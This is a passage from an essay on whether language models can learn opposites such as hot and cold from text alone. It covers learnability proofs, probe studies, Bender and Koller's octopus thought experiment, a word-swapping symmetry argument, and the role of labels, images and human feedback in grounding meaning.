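The learner can fail if values depend on context. Suppose a language contains a hidden number M, which may be infinite, and statements of the form "n is less than M". The learner asks about n = 10, 100 and 1,000, and each statement is true. M could be infinite or 1,001. However many questions the learner asks, some finite M fits all the answers, so the learner can never be sure that the next statement is also true.

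The successful case doesn't cover opposites, because their meanings depend on context. A hot day is much cooler than a hot oven, and *light* can be the opposite of *heavy* or *dark*. But the failure depends on an unlimited number of possible languages that agree on everything the learner has asked so far, and on a definition of success that allows no errors. Nothing suggests that the relation between *hot* and *cold* is hidden in this way. Merrill and colleagues say that they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect these to be harder to learn than code.

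### Weak probe scores as counter-evidence

*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* offers experimental evidence against the idea that text alone can teach opposition. Its probes recognised synonyms and antonyms less well than relations with a direction, such as that between *dog* and *animal*. The researchers call this "possible counter-evidence" to the view that people or programs can learn the senses of words purely from their distribution in text.

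The low scores do count against a stronger version of that view, in which training on text arranges words so that each relation has its own region. They are weaker evidence about the text itself. A model may fail to store something that could be learned from the text, or may store it in a form that a simple probe can't detect, and the researchers acknowledge that their probes could not find more complex patterns. Synonyms did about as badly as antonyms, although the distributional hypothesis should explain synonymy better than any other relation. This suggests a general difficulty with comparing words from separate sentences more than a specific lack of information about opposites in text. Another probe of the same Llama model recognised nearly all the antonyms when the two words appeared in the same sentence.

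### Form without meaning

The best-known argument against learning meaning from text comes from the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued in 2020 that language models learn only from form, the visible marks of language. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains. Since this relation is not part of the text, they conclude that training on form "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning" (quoted in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, 2021).

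*Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024) summarises the thought experiment that Bender and Koller use as their main illustration. Two people on land exchange messages through an underwater cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns so well that it can send messages of its own, and for a while the people do not notice. Bender and Koller argue that more complicated questions would eventually expose it, because it has never encountered the things the messages are about.

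Suppose the people often write about the weather. The octopus could learn that a hot day is not a cold one, that *scorching* is stronger than *hot*, and that people wear coats when it is cold. If the argument is right, the octopus could still come ashore on a summer afternoon and not know whether to call it *hot* or *cold*.

Not everyone accepts the octopus as a fair test. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects that an animal that joins a conversation out of loneliness must already have some concept of communication, so it poorly represents a program. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) says the octopus test has the same drawbacks as the Turing test, in which a machine passes if people take it for a human. These objections concern whether the octopus would be caught and don't explain how it could connect *hot* with heat.

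### Exchanging *hot* and *cold*

If speakers of a language swapped the words *hot* and *cold* everywhere, and the pattern of use stayed the same, no program that learned only from that pattern could tell which word named which end of the temperature scale.

The exchange has to include related words. In the invented table of counts, *hot* occurred four times with *oven* and never with *ice*, and the counts for *cold* were the reverse. Exchanging only *hot* and *cold* would produce cold ovens and hot ice, and anyone who knew what an oven was would notice. But if we also exchange *oven* and *ice*, the rows for *hot* and *cold* are the same as in the original table.

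*Scorching* breaks the symmetry because it occurred once with *oven* and would now occur once with *ice*. Adding a word with mirrored counts, such as *freezing*, and also swapping it with *scorching* would restore the symmetry.

The attribute model of Korchinski and colleagues has this symmetry built in. In that model, temperature affects the association between two words only through α_i · α_j, the product of their values (+1 or −1). Reversing the sign for every word changes nothing, since

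(−α_i) · (−α_j) = α_i · α_j

The text therefore shows which words are at the same end and which are at opposite ends, but not which end is which. With eight attributes, there are 256 (2⁸) ways to assign the ends, and all predict the same text.

The exchange doesn't change the relation of opposition, because *hot* is still the opposite of *cold*. It is therefore compatible with the general theorem of Merrill and colleagues, which requires texts to differ only when two interpretations disagree about a relation. Text can determine that two words are opposites even if it can't determine which end of the scale each one names.

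### Asymmetries in use

Real languages are not perfectly symmetrical. In the Brown Corpus, *cold* is somewhat more frequent than *hot*. *Cold* is also the name of an illness, and *hot* can mean "spicy". *Good* usually comes before *bad*. Even small asymmetries like these can give each word a unique place in the pattern.

*Lexinvariant Language Models* (Huang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a language that has only two texts, *ababab* and *babbbb*. Suppose a reader sees *aba* and doesn't know whether the letters have been exchanged. This could be the start of the first text, or the start of the second with its letters exchanged. The two texts differ by more than an exchange of letters, so the next letter resolves the ambiguity. If it is *b*, the reader is seeing the first text, and if it is *a*, the second.

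They then trained a transformer in which each letter receives a new random vector in every text, so "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke" are equivalent inputs. They tested it on English in which a code replaced each letter with another symbol. By the end of 512-character texts, a probe on the model's vectors identified the true letters with 99.6% accuracy, so the pattern of use alone was enough to tell the letters apart.

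This is impressive, but letters are an easy case because there are few of them, each occurs many times, and their frequencies differ widely. With a vocabulary of 32,000 words and word pieces, the model caught up with an ordinary one much more slowly, since most words hardly recur in so short a text. Huang and colleagues also trained the probe on the true letters, so it matched coded symbols to those letters rather than to anything outside the text.

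The same limit applies to *hot* and *cold*. A learner could discover that one of them is more frequent and occurs with *oven*, *fire* and *boil*, and so recognise that word even in a coded text. But these links to other words show which word means "hot" only if the learner already knows what some of the other words mean, such as *fire*. A learner that knows none of the words has only a larger pattern to connect to the world.

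Numbers partly close the gap. People write "two metres tall" but not normally "two metres short", and higher temperatures in degrees go with *hot*, so text can show that *tall* and *hot* belong with larger numbers. Text can also provide direct examples of some opposites, because it has length and order. A program can compare a long word with a short one, or the first sentence with the last. For these opposites, text alone may be enough to establish which end is which, but it contains no such example of heat.

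### A few labels or perceptions

The most plausible view is that text supplies most of the structure, including which words are opposites and how other words relate to them, while a small amount of outside information determines which end of each dimension is which. In the attribute model, one label per dimension is enough. Once a learner knows that *hot* is the word for high temperatures, it can use the pattern in the text to place *scorching* and *boiling* at the same end and *cold* and *freezing* at the other.

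Many methods for word vectors already work this way. When Kozlowski and colleagues built their axis from *kind* to *cruel*, they decided which word of each pair to subtract from the other, and this choice determined which end meant kindness. The vectors then supplied the positions of hundreds of other words on it. In Luisto's study, synonyms and opposites formed separate groups before the program used any labels, but it needed labelled pairs to identify which group was which.

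Perception could replace the label. A child who touches a warm radiator while someone says "hot" learns to connect the word with a feeling, and language can extend that connection to words for things the child has never felt. After only one such experience, the child might think that *hot* means "metal", so several would be safer. Paperno describes a system that used outside information in a similar way. It wrote captions for photographs of the British countryside and represented nearby places by their distance, compass direction, size and type. For a picture of canal locks near Hatton, a standard captioning program placed the scene "just west of horton village", while the new system correctly mentioned Hatton. A compass direction connects *west* to a position, which sentences about villages cannot do by themselves.

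Images may not solve the problem, however. *Readout Blindness* (2026) examines models that score how well a caption fits an image. "The cup is left of the plate" and "the plate is left of the cup" contain the same words but describe opposite arrangements. The paper proves that both captions must get the same score if the scoring method encodes each word without context and treats the relation between the nouns symmetrically. The networks that supply the scores still retain the direction of the relation, but, as with cosine similarity, the comparison does not use that information.

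The two sides disagree mainly about whether the missing connection is part of a word's meaning. Arseniev-Koehler explains that Sahlgren distinguished a weak reading of the distributional hypothesis from a strong one. On the weak reading, meaning is correlated with patterns of use, whatever meaning may be. On the strong reading, the pattern of use is the meaning. The strong reading is close to linguistic structuralism, which defines words by their relations to each other. In structuralism, the concept of good depends on its contrast with evil, and that contrast comes entirely from within the system of language.

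A strict structuralist would say that swapping *hot* and *cold*, along with all related words, changes no meanings, so text lacks nothing. Bender and Koller disagree because the swap changes what the words are about. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* finds their proof convincing if meaning is defined as a relation between language and an external reality, but notes that there are other mainstream definitions. *The Singleton Fallacy* separates structural knowledge, which text alone can provide, from the ability to act in the world, which also requires connecting words to physical skills. This distinction seems right for opposites. A program that compiles a thesaurus must represent *hot* and *cold* as opposites, but a robot that runs a bath must also connect each word to the correct tap.

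In a chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts, Icard and colleagues found no definitive reason to think either that large models could never understand language or that they certainly could. They stress that training data limits the information a model receives about the world. The dispute about opposites is a small example of this limit. The missing information may be as little as one label per scale, but it has to come from the text or another source.

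### Why current assistants are not a clean test

An assistant that correctly says fire is hot does not show that text alone can teach opposition, since its developers may have trained it on more than text. Many assistants also learn from images, which can connect *hot* with flames and steam, and from people's ratings of their answers. A rater who marks down the statement that ice is hot supplies the kind of label that, according to the exchange argument, is missing from text. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) notes that some researchers believe the training of certain language models already goes beyond form. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* left out models trained on images or human preferences for this reason, and suggests that such models may overcome some of the weaknesses it found.

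Training on human feedback also interferes with the entailment test. The test assumes that a model's probabilities reflect how often people write something, but this training shifts them towards the answers people prefer. Merrill and colleagues warn that the theory may apply less well to such models.

The training data for a text-only model usually includes dictionaries, thesauri and physics textbooks. These are text, so they count as evidence about what text can teach. But a model trained on the sentence "*hot* is the opposite of *cold*" may not have learned the opposition from how people talk about soup and weather. And if it outputs that fire is hot, it may only be completing a common sentence, as the octopus could.

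A cleaner experiment would train two models on the same ordinary text, without dictionaries, and give only one of them images. Both would then learn from one labelled example that *hot* goes with high thermometer readings, and would have to place words such as *tepid*, *scalding* and *chilly* on the same scale. If text supplies the structure and lacks only the label, the text-only model should do nearly as well as the other. If it places the words no better than chance, text lacks more than the exchange argument implies.
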